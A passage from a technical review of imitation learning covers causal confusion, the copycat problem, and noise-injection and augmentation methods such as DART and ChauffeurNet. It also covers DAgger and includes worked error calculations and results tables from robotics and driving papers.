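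The paper calls the loss "perplexity", but it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action, so lower is better. With the direction of travel at the top, adding history lowered the loss from 0.989 to 0.834. But when driving with history, the car covered only about half as much distance before the game's driver had to take over as it did without history, and it had almost twice as many collisions. The collision rates varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 2.55 without history and 5.72 with it, but the pattern was the same when north was at the top.

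Wang and colleagues had also disturbed the expert's steering every 30 seconds so that the data would include some corrections, but this did not prevent the problem. They attribute it to behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data. De Haan and colleagues consider the same numbers strong evidence of causal confusion. The table alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict a clone that matches the expert's recorded actions better but drives worse.

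### Searching for the real causes

Analysing the recording more carefully does not necessarily reveal which input is misleading. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the expert's action. The two real causes provided 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the misleading input, the previous action, provided 0.654, which makes it more informative than one of the real causes. A standard test measures how much each input adds once the previous state and action are known. The simulator calculates the new state from those two, so the inputs add almost nothing. All three fell below 0.03 bits, and the test would have rejected the real causes along with the false one.

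Their remedy is therefore to experiment. Each of the n inputs may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They train a single network to learn a policy for every graph. On each training example, they set a random subset of the inputs to zero and give the network a list of the ones that remain. They then find the subset that works best in practice, using one of two methods.

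The first way is to let the clone act. The algorithm picks a subset of the inputs, runs the policy that uses only those inputs for one episode, and records the total reward. It then fits a linear model that scores each input by how the reward changes when the policy receives it, and uses the scores to choose the next subset. This avoids trying all 16,384 combinations of the 14 inputs in Hopper. The second way is to ask the expert. The algorithm collects states by running a mixture of the policies, selects the states where the policies' actions differ most, and asks the expert what to do there. If one policy brakes because the light is on and another drives on because the road is clear, the expert's answer shows which is right.

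Running the policies identified the correct causes within tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper. Asking the expert also identified them with few queries. DAgger, which trains on the expert's labels for states the learner reached, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

The search has several limits. It works best when each input describes one thing. When the experimenters mixed MountainCar's three inputs together by a fixed rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The pixels of an image are mixed in a similar way, so for the Atari games a separate network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. In those games, the search worked only when it used rewards, not expert queries. The search also has to let a clone act on wrong guesses about the causes,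 which is harmless in Pong but could be dangerous when driving on a road.

Even a successful search only removes a false cue. It doesn't add examples of what to do near the edge of the road, so a clone that uses the right inputs can still reach states that the recording doesn't cover.

### The copycat problem

In all of these tests, the misleading input was the previous action or something that revealed it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that this is the most common form of causal confusion, and call it the *copycat problem*. A network can infer the previous action even when it isn't given as an input. From two successive camera frames, it can work out how fast the car is moving and whether it is speeding up, and from that what the driver was just doing.

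Their example is a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes on every frame until the light turns green and presses the throttle on every frame after that. A clone that always repeats the previous action predicts the driver correctly on every frame except the one where the light changes, but when it drives the car itself, it never moves off.

A small calculation shows why training can favor such a clone. Suppose the expert changes between braking and driving on a fraction s of frames. On each frame, the clone repeats the previous action with probability c. Otherwise it looks at the scene, which it misreads with probability e. In the recording, the previous action is always the expert's own, so the clone's error is

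error on the recording = c · s + (1 − c) · e

At ten frames a second, a driver who changes pedals once a minute has s = 1/600. If the clone misreads 2 percent of scenes and never copies, its error is 2 percent. If it copies 99 percent of the time, its error falls to about 0.19 percent. In use, however, the previous action is the clone's own. After a wrong action, the chance that it does the right thing on the next frame is

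chance of correction = (1 − c) · (1 − e)

which is 98 percent for the clone that never copies and about 1 percent for the other. The first clone's mistakes last for a single frame, and the second clone's last for ten seconds on average. This chance of correction plays the same part as r, the chance of getting out of the ditch, in the previous section. Copying has cut the error on the recording by a factor of more than ten and the chance of recovery by a factor of a hundred. A real network weighs the two cues together instead of choosing between them at random, but the same trade-off applies.

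The copycat problem damages recovery in particular. In an ordinary off-distribution state, a clone has no training to guide it but may still guess correctly, whereas a copycat clone that has just made a mistake has learned to repeat it. Language models also take their own earlier output as input, so they may have the same problem.

To look for copying in practice, Wen and colleagues trained clones on six simulated robot tasks. The clones saw the robot's joint positions at the current and previous step, but not its speed. The researchers then used a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Clones with more predictable actions tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. In one recorded failure,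 a walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same motion and never bent. In a running task, some clones never started to move.

Discarding the history would also discard information about speed, which a single frame doesn't show. That is why clones with two frames earned more reward than clones with one in five of the six tasks. For the running robot, the average reward was 820 with two frames and −38 with one. But copying kept the clones from getting the full benefit of the second frame.

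### Removing the cue with recorded data alone

If engineers already know that the previous action is the misleading cue, they can try to remove it without running the clone or asking the expert anything. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) does this with two connected networks. The first receives the current image and the six before it, and learns to predict how much the expert's action changes from one step to the next. Knowing the previous action helps little with this prediction, but seeing a pedestrian step into the road helps a lot. The second network receives the current image and the features the first extracted from the history, and chooses the action. Training the second network doesn't change the first, so it can't teach the first to pass on the previous action.

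The clones trained on 100 hours of driving and were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. In dense traffic in the town used for training, clones that saw only the current image completed an average of 13.1 runs. Ordinary clones that also saw the image history averaged 34.1, and clones with the new design averaged 52.0. Many of the ordinary clones with the image history stopped for an obstacle and never started again.

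Chuang and colleagues also tested directly for copying. At moments when the car was moving and the clone had chosen to keep driving, they replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to the network to be standing still. The ordinary clone changed its decision and stopped in 40.88 percent of cases, although nothing in the scene required it. The new design did so in 16.18 percent. The network gets much the same input when the car has just stopped by mistake, so this test comes close to measuring how often the clone would fail to start moving again.

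Removing the cue may not account for all of the improvement. In a variant, the first network learned to predict the previous action itself, which should have made copying easier. That variant still completed 47.0 runs, much closer to the full method's 52.0 than to the ordinary clone's 34.1. Much of the gain may therefore have come from splitting the network in two rather than from what the first network learned to predict.

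A more recent test uses recordings of real traffic. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) point out in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that in most driving data, a car's motion over the next few seconds follows closely from its motion over the last second, so a planner can score well by continuing the car's current path. They took 3,888 scenes from a collection published by the self-driving company Waymo and created 9,096 test cases by keeping the same one-second history but giving the car other possible destinations, such as a left turn where the recorded driver had gone straight on. Each planner controlled the car in simulation, so its actions affected the situations it faced next. The table compares a planner trained only by imitation with one that added reinforcement learning, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

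| Planner and destinations | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement, original | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Imitation, varied | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement, varied | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

With varied destinations, the imitation planner reached its goal much less often and got stuck in almost half the runs. Adding reinforcement learning nearly eliminated getting stuck, but the share of runs that ended in a collision or off the road doubled, from 24.5 to 49.1 percent. Many of the cars that no longer got stuck crashed instead. A planner trained with reinforcement learning alone reached the goal in only about 4 percent of runs on either test.

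The drop with varied destinations also reflects more than copying, because the imitation planner isn't given the destination. It predicts six possible paths from the recent traffic and the map. For the varied destinations, Zhou and colleagues had it follow whichever path ended nearest the goal. When it instead followed the most probable path, as it did with the original destinations, it reached the varied ones in 20.6 percent of cases. Even a planner that did no copying would miss a left turn if it had not been told to make one.

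### The case against a causal explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but argue that causal confusion is the wrong explanation. A *confounder* misleads a learner when it affects both an input and the expert's action and the learner can't see it. They found no such hidden factor in the experiments that added the previous action as an input, because the clone had access to everything the expert's decision depended on.

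In the dashboard example, the light is misleading only when taken alone, and the image also shows the road. If the recording includes enough frames in which the light is on and the road is clear, a clone can learn that the driver doesn't brake then. Such frames occur just after a pedestrian has left the road, but in the earlier example there is only one for every 30 frames of braking, so a clone that gets them wrong adds very little to its training loss. When the clone drives, its own mistakes make the same combination common. On this view, the problem is covariate shift again, because the clone relies on an input that predicts the expert's action well, and its own actions then change how often different values of that input occur.

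If the policy class contains the expert and the recording covers every situation, cloning will find the right policy given enough data, even when some inputs are misleading. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to too little data or to models that can't represent the expert. They divide imitation problems into three regimes.

In the *easy* regime, the policy class contains the expert. More data and a flexible enough model will bring the error toward zero, so little error is left to compound.

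In the *hard* regime, the policy class does not contain the expert, so some error is unavoidable. The clone also reaches states that the expert never visits, and the recording doesn't show what to do there. The gap between the clone's performance and the expert's can grow as εH², and avoiding this requires an expert who can answer questions about the states the clone reaches.

Between these two is what they call the *Goldilocks* regime. The class again lacks the expert, but the expert sometimes visits every state the clone will reach. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does. A clone that disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the expert's states can disagree at a rate of at most Cε in its own. Putting this into the recoverability bound from the previous section gives

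extra cost ≤ min{C · μεH, εH²}

The two drivers from the first section show what determines C. Suppose a clone spends one second in 100 more than 50 centimetres from the centre of the lane. The relaxed driver spent one second in 34 that far out, which is more than the clone. The attentive driver spent one second in 67,000 there, so the ratio for those positions is about 670. Both recordings satisfy the condition, but the guarantee is very weak for the attentive driver's recording.

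For problems in the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE, which needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. In the simplest version, running the clone in the simulator shows which states it reaches, and training then gives more weight to the recorded examples from those states. A single frame with the light on and the road clear might count as much as hundreds of ordinary ones. Retraining changes which states the clone reaches, so the two steps have to alternate. If the weights are accurate, the factor C disappears from the bound. But weighting can't help with a state that is missing from the recording.

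Spencer's team also found that the field's usual tests mostly belong to the easy regime. With 25 expert demonstrations, plain behavioral cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 against 5,496 on a two-legged walking task. On a running task it slightly exceeded the expert, with 4,605 against 4,487. The largest gap was on a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 against 4,186 and varied widely between training runs. When the team repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak results for cloning, stronger optimization and different models produced reasonable results, which suggests that weak training contributed to the original failures. Because most of these tests are easy, good scores on them are weak evidence of how a clone would cope on tasks where errors compound.

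### Where the two accounts disagree

On all the accounts, a clone can depend on the wrong input, and seeing the consequences of its own actions would expose this. The accounts differ on whether more demonstrations of the same kind should help. If the only problem is limited data or a poor model, the harm from an extra input should shrink as either improves. In the copycat calculation, copying lowers the training error only while e, the rate at which the clone misreads the scene, is greater than s, the rate at which the expert changes action. Once the clone misreads fewer than one scene in 600, looking at the road gives a lower training error than copying. If the cause is a hidden factor, the harm should remain however much data the clone receives, as Spencer and colleagues concede.

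The original experiments fit both accounts, since some clones caught up with more demonstrations and others did not. More recently, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained almost 200 robot policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, separately varying the amount of data, the network design and the length of the history. In two tasks that a robot can do without memory, pushing a T-shaped block and fitting a square nut onto a peg, longer histories reduced the success rate when demonstrations were scarce. The drop shrank with more data, and for the nut it was no longer statistically significant at the largest amount. In a simple lifting task, there was no drop at any amount. One common network design often failed completely with long histories, while another did well with the same demonstrations.

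These results favor Spencer's account for these robot tasks. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that policies with long histories overfit when data are limited, which makes the covariate shift worse. However, they did not test directly for causal confusion, and they note that nobody has yet done so rigorously for this kind of policy. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding history still often hurts robots trained by imitation, partly because they copy past actions and partly because a long history contains many other irrelevant patterns they can learn.

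The accounts also lead to different advice about the suspect input. The clone is better off without it if it is a false cause, but removing it discards useful information if the clone has just learned to use it badly. Agarwal and colleagues point out that policies with short histories can get stuck repeating a motion that keeps failing. A robot with no record of its last attempt can't tell that it should try something else, so history can help with recovery as well as prevent it. Some recent policies even seem to depend too little on their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) describes robot policies that lose the connection between past and future actions, and trains them to predict both, which is almost the reverse of the copycat remedies.

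Removing the input is the right choice when there really is a hidden factor. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tests such a case with a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way through a windy maze. The wind disturbs the robot's compass, and the clone can't observe the wind. Ordinary clones respond to the disturbed compass as if the robot's heading had changed, and turn into walls when the wind changes direction. The paper's causal methods ignore the compass and steer by the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

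## Does disturbing the expert during demonstrations teach recovery?

*Noise injection* adds examples of recovery to the recording, which removing a misleading input does not do. Software disturbs the expert's actions during recording, so the expert drifts off course and has to steer back. Because the expert supplies these corrections, the method doesn't need the geometry that Pomerleau's shifted images required.

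At each step, the expert chooses an action. The software adds a random disturbance to it and executes the sum, but records the action the expert chose. The disturbance puts the car or robot in a state the expert would have avoided, so the next entry in the recording shows what the expert does there.

The table shows four seconds of a disturbed drive by the attentive driver from the first section, who removes half of any distance from the centre of the lane each second. Values are in centimetres, positive to the right and negative to the left.

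| Second | Position | Driver's chosen move (recorded) | Disturbance (not recorded) | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +24 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | −12 | +16 | 28 |
| 3 | 28 | −14 | −10 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | −22 | −20 |

All four recorded pairs of position and move fit the driver's rule, and two of them show corrections from more than 20 centimetres out. The software causes the swerves and never records them as labels, which avoids Pomerleau's objection to having the driver swerve.

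Over a long drive, disturbing the driver greatly increases coverage. Adding disturbances with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres to the bumps and wind raises the attentive driver's spread from less than 12 centimetres to about 26. The car is then more than 50 centimetres off for about one second in 19, instead of one in 67,000. This is more often than with the relaxed driver, and the attentive driver still makes every correction.

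### Matching the disturbance to the clone

If the disturbance is too small, the recording still covers only a narrow range of states, and if it is too large, the expert spends the demonstration in states that the clone would never reach. *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) therefore tries to make the disturbances about as large as the clone's own errors.

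Their reasoning starts from the gap between the clone's total loss in the states it reaches itself and its total loss in the disturbed expert's states. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, then

gap ≤ H · √(½ · KL)

where H is the horizon and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Here it compares the clone's trajectories with the disturbed expert's. Without disturbances, the divergence is infinite as soon as the clone does something the expert never would. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes the divergence finite. That alone is a weak guarantee, because the gap can't exceed H anyway, so the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 2.

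The noise that minimizes the divergence is the noise that makes the clone's actions most probable as disturbed versions of the expert's. For Gaussian noise, its covariance matrix is

Σ = average of (clone's action − expert's action)(clone's action − expert's action)ᵀ

When the action is a single number, such as the sideways move in the table, the matrix is the mean squared disagreement between the clone and the driver. If the clone's moves typically differ from the driver's by 6 centimetres, the disturbances have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. For a robot with several joints, the matrix also describes which joints err most and which tend to err together.

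The average should run over the states the final clone will reach, but that clone doesn't exist until the data have been collected. DART therefore works in rounds. The engineers record some demonstrations, train a first clone, measure its disagreements with the expert on demonstrations held back from training, and use the result to set the noise for the next batch. They can also rescale the noise using a guess, α, of the final clone's total squared error over a run. The matrix then determines only the relative size of the disturbances in each direction, and α sets their overall size.

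For tasks with a fixed list of actions, the software replaces the expert's action with a different one, chosen at random, with probability ε. The best ε is the rate at which the clone's action differs from the expert's. In the road-and-ditch task, a rate of 1 percent would put the expert in the ditch about once in 100 steps, and each visit would add an example of the expert reversing out to the training data.

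### What DART achieved

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four walking and running robots simulated in MuJoCo. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the clones were trained on only 50 state-action pairs from each of its runs. DART performed as well as DAgger on all four robots, while plain cloning fell short on two, Walker and Humanoid.

DART and DAgger differed most in practice on Humanoid, a human-like figure with 17 controls. DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained the policy after every demonstration. During data collection, DART's disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5 percent, while DAgger's policies earned over 80 percent less than the expert. Policies that perform so poorly could make a physical robot fall repeatedly.

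The experiment also included noise of a fixed size, equally strong in every direction, which did badly. This noise may have been too strong, with a variance of 1 for each control, or 17 in total for Humanoid, though Laskey and colleagues take the result as evidence that the noise needs fitting. In a further test, noise with randomly chosen directions performed as well as DART when its total variance was 0.5, and sometimes far worse when the total was much higher or lower. In these tasks, the size of the disturbances mattered more than their direction.

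In the second experiment, the experts were four people with robotics experience. They operated a Toyota robot to push aside food boxes and bottles in a cupboard and clear a path to a bottle of mustard. Each person gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions: no disturbance, disturbances with three times the variance of the first clone's errors, and disturbances with six times that variance. For each person and condition, the researchers trained a policy on the first 10 demonstrations plus the 30 from that condition, then ran it 20 times from different starting arrangements.

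Plain cloning succeeded in 49 percent of runs on average, and DART with the smaller disturbances succeeded in 79 percent. The paper reports this relative gain as a 62 percent improvement. DART with the larger disturbances succeeded in only 72 percent, possibly because they were too strong for the operators to handle well. The test measured only how well the robot cleared a path, because a pre-planned motion did the final grasp. The sample was also small, with four operators.

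Laskey and colleagues point out that DART does not help if the clone can represent the expert exactly and has enough data. This matches the easy regime that Spencer and colleagues described.

### Why noise covers the errors that grow

The 2022 paper *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* proved that disturbing a deterministic expert with noise can give a better guarantee for the imitator than the best one available without noise, though the disturbed expert may itself perform worse. Neither that result nor DART's bound shows which corrections a clone's training data must include. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on action chunking was discussed earlier, address that question for systems that are unstable without the expert.

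In these systems, no algorithm that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. For example, an expert who keeps a pole perfectly upright never shows how hard to push when it tilts, so several experts who would react differently to a tilt could produce the same recording.

Random disturbances produce tilts, and they produce most evidence where it is most useful. Zhang and colleagues describe this with a matrix W, called the controllability Gramian. It is approximately the covariance of the offset from the expert's path after t steps, if every action receives a random disturbance of unit variance. With disturbances of variance σ²,

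covariance of the offset ≈ σ² · W

Suppose the expert removes 10 percent of an offset per step in one direction and 80 percent in another. If both directions are disturbed equally, the formula from the first section gives a spread of about 2.3σ in the first and 1.02σ in the second. The clone's own mistakes also enter the system through its actions, so they build up most in the first direction, where the disturbed recording covers the widest range of offsets.

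There may be some directions in which no action can move the system, so noise adds no examples there. The clone's mistakes also hardly move the system in those directions. In a smooth system, an error of size ε in the reachable directions causes an offset of only about ε² in the others. The expert therefore doesn't have to visit every state near its path, which many earlier theories of exploration required.

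### Clean labels and mixed recordings

The recorded action must be the one the expert intended. In the second row of the table above, the driver chose to move 12 centimetres to the left, but the car went 4 centimetres to the right. If the label were the executed move, that row would teach a clone already right of centre to go further right. Random errors in labels tend to average out with enough data, but until then they add to the clone's own errors.

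Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with disturbances of about 0.4 in each control on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the executed actions did very badly, while training on the intended actions did better than plain cloning. The 2026 paper *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves a related worst-case result. Once an expert's noise level exceeds roughly 1/H, where H is the horizon, any guarantee for learning from its recorded actions worsens exponentially as H grows.

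Clean labels are not sufficient if every demonstration is disturbed. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who cancels any offset in one step:

next offset = offset + action, where the expert's action = −offset

Each new offset equals the latest disturbance, so without disturbances the offset is zero from the second step on. If the disturbances are spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the fraction that lands within half the ball's radius is 1 in 2^d. In 17 dimensions, that is 1 in 131,072. A recording of reasonable size would then contain no examples from near the centre, where the undisturbed expert spends all its time. A clone can match every label in that recording and still act wrongly at the centre, a mistake that a single undisturbed run would expose.

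Engineers could make this gap harmless by using very small disturbances, but then the recordings would again contain few corrections. Mixing clean and disturbed runs solves the problem without shrinking the disturbances.

### The guarantee for a mixed recording

The main theorem, which Zhang and colleagues call Theorem 2, covers a recording in which half the runs are clean and half are disturbed:

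error in use ≤ C · (H / σ²) · error on the mixed recording

The error in use is the expected sum of the squared gaps between the clone's path and the expert's, in both states and actions, with each step's contribution capped at 1. The error on the recording is the expected sum of the squared gaps between the clone's actions and the expert's intended ones. The constant C depends on the system and the policies but not on the horizon.

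The error on the recording is a sum over H steps, so a fixed error per step gives a bound that grows with H². For a task of 300 steps, H² is 90,000, while 2^H has 91 digits. If the error on the recording is small enough and large errors are rare enough, the factor of H disappears as well. Halving σ makes the bound four times as large, so stronger disturbances give a tighter bound. But σ must stay below a limit that depends on how sharply the system and the policies curve, because the argument relies on the response to small offsets being nearly linear.

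Strong noise helped in the experiments, as predicted. On HalfCheetah, clones trained on an even mix of clean and disturbed runs did about as well as those trained with DAgger or DART, even though the mix was collected all at once and the other two methods had five rounds of data collection. Stronger disturbances worked better, up to a point. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones. On Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART. DAgger's early policies performed poorly, and DART sometimes shaped the noise too aggressively. The humanoid falls over if pushed too hard, so the experimenters capped the noise at a level where the expert still completed about 80 percent of the possible steps.

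Noise also helped in the tool-hanging task, which is stable without it. But it doesn't combine well with long action chunks, because a policy that outputs 16 actions from one observation can't predict the disturbances during those 16 steps. The expert's reactions to those disturbances then look like random variation in the actions the policy is trained to output.

From the theorem, Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require going back to the expert after each round of training. This depends on several assumptions:

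- The expert always does the same thing in the same state.
- The expert can steady the system after a disturbance.
- The system, the expert and the clone all respond smoothly.

They leave open how much repeated questions would add in practice.

Human demonstrators do not meet the first assumption, because they draw on memory and on other information the recording leaves out (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*). In four simulated tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that long chunks helped mainly by letting policies with short memories imitate experts who rely on the past. On a furniture-assembly task, steps to reduce compounding errors changed the best chunk length much less than switching to an expert without memory did. Zhang and colleagues had explained the tool-hanging result by compounding errors, but Zeng and colleagues suspect it came from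 a small training set or from keeping only the successful runs of an expert that failed about 30 percent of the time. If a clone fails because it can't remember what the demonstrator remembered, more examples of recovery won't supply the missing information.

### Disturbing the recording instead of the expert

Software can also disturb a finished recording, as Pomerleau's did, so the expert can drive undisturbed. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, used this method at the self-driving company Waymo after finding that 30 million examples of human driving, or about 60 days, were not enough for plain cloning. In the middle of a recorded path, they moved the car by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new position to the original end, so the second half showed the car returning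 to the road. Their network received an overhead map instead of a camera image, which made the shifted views easy to draw.

The curve also includes the swerve away from the original path, so the researchers gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight to keep the network from learning to swerve. In 20 simulated tests, the car approached a bend off-centre and pointing the wrong way. The clone trained without altered paths never recovered, while clones trained with them recovered only in the slower half of the tests. Versions that also learned from penalties for collisions and leaving the road, with less weight on imitation, recovered in all 20. Yet the clone trained without altered paths predicted human driving more accurately than the final version, the same mismatch between prediction and performance as in the previous section.

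*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms. The policies predict the next 20 actions from the current state. During training, Park and Lee slightly alter the recorded positions of the arm's joints and require only the last 10 predicted actions to match the demonstration. The first 10 have no target, so the policy can find its own way back. Ordinary noise augmentation keeps the original target for all 20 actions, which mainly teaches the policy to ignore the alteration.

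They tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. The table gives the average success rates.

| Policy | Plain cloning | Altered input, original target | Altered input, free first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| ACT | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
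| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| KDPE | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% |

The new method improved every policy by between 6.7 and 11.8 percentage points, but the true gains may be smaller. For each task, Park and Lee report the best of several settings, measured over 50 attempts. If three settings all had a true success rate of 50 percent, choosing the best result would add about six points on average by chance.

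A separate measurement gives more direct evidence of recovery. Park and Lee started the policies from states that the plain clones had drifted into and measured how far the arm's predicted positions were from the nearest demonstrated ones. With four of the six policies, the new method brought the arm closer to the demonstrations. With the two diffusion-based policies, the arm still moved away, but less than it did without the method. All the tests were in simulation, and the method alters only the arm's own position, so it can teach an arm to return to its path but not to pick up a cup it has dropped.

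Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, combine altered recordings with DART's idea of matching the noise to the clone. They estimate the clone's errors by sampling its predictions along recorded expert paths, then generate examples of returning to the path from states those errors would lead to. In simulated reaching tasks, this performed as well as the best fixed noise level, without the need to try several levels. The expert was a planning program, so the experiment did not test how well the method suits people. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes another recent approach, which learns how observations and actions go together in the demonstrations and generates new pairs.

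### Random pushes and systematic mistakes

A clone's errors often have a pattern that random noise lacks. For example, a clone might always pull 10 centimetres per second to the right. DART measures only the mean squared error, so it would disturb the expert with random pushes of the same typical size that average zero. If the driver removes a tenth of the offset each second, these pushes spread the car's position by about 23 centimetres around the centre. With the same rate of correction, the clone's constant pull makes the car settle 100 centimetres to the right of the centre, where the disturbed recording would contain almost no data.

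In *Robotic Data Inoculation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether more targeted disturbances help. While a person operated a robot arm, a second policy added small changes to the person's commands. This policy was trained to complete the task using the data recorded so far. Early on, it often made the kind of mistakes that a policy trained on the same data would make.

Clones pushed a USB-C cable through a tight opening in 37 percent of attempts when trained on clean demonstrations, 48 percent when the demonstrations included random disturbances, and 66 percent when they included learned disturbances. For balancing two cubes on a third, the success rates were 38, 40 and 50 percent. Removing a key from a keyboard had success rates of 63, 69 and 72 percent, which are too close to separate the methods given the variation between recording sessions. When the researchers used the recordings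 for reinforcement learning instead of cloning, random disturbances lowered success on the keyboard task from 81 to 67 percent.

The difference may be due to when the corrections happened. In the cube task, nearly all failures happen while the robot is placing the cubes, and the learned disturbances led to the most corrections in that phase. With random noise, many corrections came after the robot had let go and was moving away, when little could go wrong. But as training went on, the learned disturbances also began to help the operators, who eventually succeeded more often with them than without. Part of the gain may come from better demonstrations rather than more examples of recovery.

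### Tired operators and large mistakes

Disturbances make demonstrating harder. Li and colleagues found that operators had trouble reacting when the direction of the push changed too often, so the researchers kept each push constant for half a second. Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) note in *Disturbance Injection under Partial Automation* that constantly having to recover adds to the operator's workload on long tasks. Their system automates parts of the task and disturbs the operator only during the manual parts. It does not disturb the switch between automatic and manual control, because frequent switching could cause dangerous mistakes.

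If the operator corrects badly, the clone learns bad corrections. Disturbance methods usually assume optimal demonstrations, and Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) warn in *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* that these methods can produce poor policies when demonstration quality varies. One alternative is to ask operators to work more slowly. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) reports that fluent operators line up a part in a few frames and almost never misalign it. Deliberate demonstrations, in which about half the frames showed alignment, included many small corrections and raised the success rate to 75 percent. Showing the policy the existing alignment frames more often helped less, because repetition doesn't add corrections.

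Noise also can't help a policy that can't represent what the expert does. In a simulated task from *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), a robot had to sweep boxes off a table, which it could do in more than one way. Policies that could represent only one course of action failed almost every time, with or without injected noise.

Other mistakes are too large for this method. A push near a cliff can end the demonstration, and a fragile part may break before the operator can respond. Where mistakes are irreversible, the safe amount of noise may be too small to show much recovery. Some mistakes are reversible but don't begin as small deviations. A driver who takes the wrong exit may still be centred in the lane, and adding noise to the steering won't show a clone how to get back to the motorway. To record that recovery, someone has to either wait for the clone to make the wrong choice or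 make it on purpose, as an author of training text might insert a false step and then correct it.

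## Is it better to label the learner's own mistakes?

Nobody can list a clone's wrong turnings in advance, but engineers can find them by letting the clone drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects *on-policy data*, meaning data from states that the learner itself reached. The method works in rounds:

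1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the current policy and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert's answers don't affect the run. If the learner steers toward the verge, the car goes there, and the expert then gives the right action for that position. The data therefore include the off-distribution states that this learner tends to reach.

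In the road-and-ditch task from earlier, one round of labeling is enough. The expert gives the label "reverse" to every step that the first clone spends stuck in the ditch. If the retrained clone still errs on 1 percent of steps, it gets out on the next step 99 times in 100 and spends about one step in 100 in the ditch.

An early policy may be so poor that most of the states it reaches are useless for training. DAgger can therefore let the expert control some steps, with a probability that shrinks each round.

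### Why the guarantee depends on recoverability

Retraining changes where the learner goes, so a policy that has learned from the last round's mistakes could make entirely new ones. Ross and colleagues used the theory of *online learning* to show that this can't go on forever. There, a learner makes one choice per round and then finds out its loss, a measure of how bad the choice was. The losses may change from round to round. The learner's *regret* is the gap between its average loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight. Some methods bring the regret toward zero as the number of rounds grows, however the losses change.

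In DAgger, each choice is a policy, and its cost is its error in the states it reached itself. Training on all the data so far means picking the policy that would have done best in every earlier round. This brings the regret toward zero if the training loss is *strongly convex*, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. (The loss of a modern neural network generally isn't, so the theorem covers such networks only loosely.) After N rounds,

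average error of the N policies, each in its own states ≤ ε_N + regret

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states together. At least one of the N policies does as well as their average, so at least one has a low error in the states it reaches itself, which cloning does not guarantee.

The rest follows from the recoverability bound in the second section, where μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH,

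extra cost ≤ μ · H · ε_N + a constant

On a task like the cliff example, where μ is as large as H, this bound grows with H², so DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

DAgger can also gain little because one policy has to fit the expert's behavior on the road, on the verge and in the ditch. A simple model may not manage all three, so ε_N may be larger than a clone's error on the expert's states. There is also little to improve where cloning already matches the expert, as it nearly did on most of the field's usual tests.

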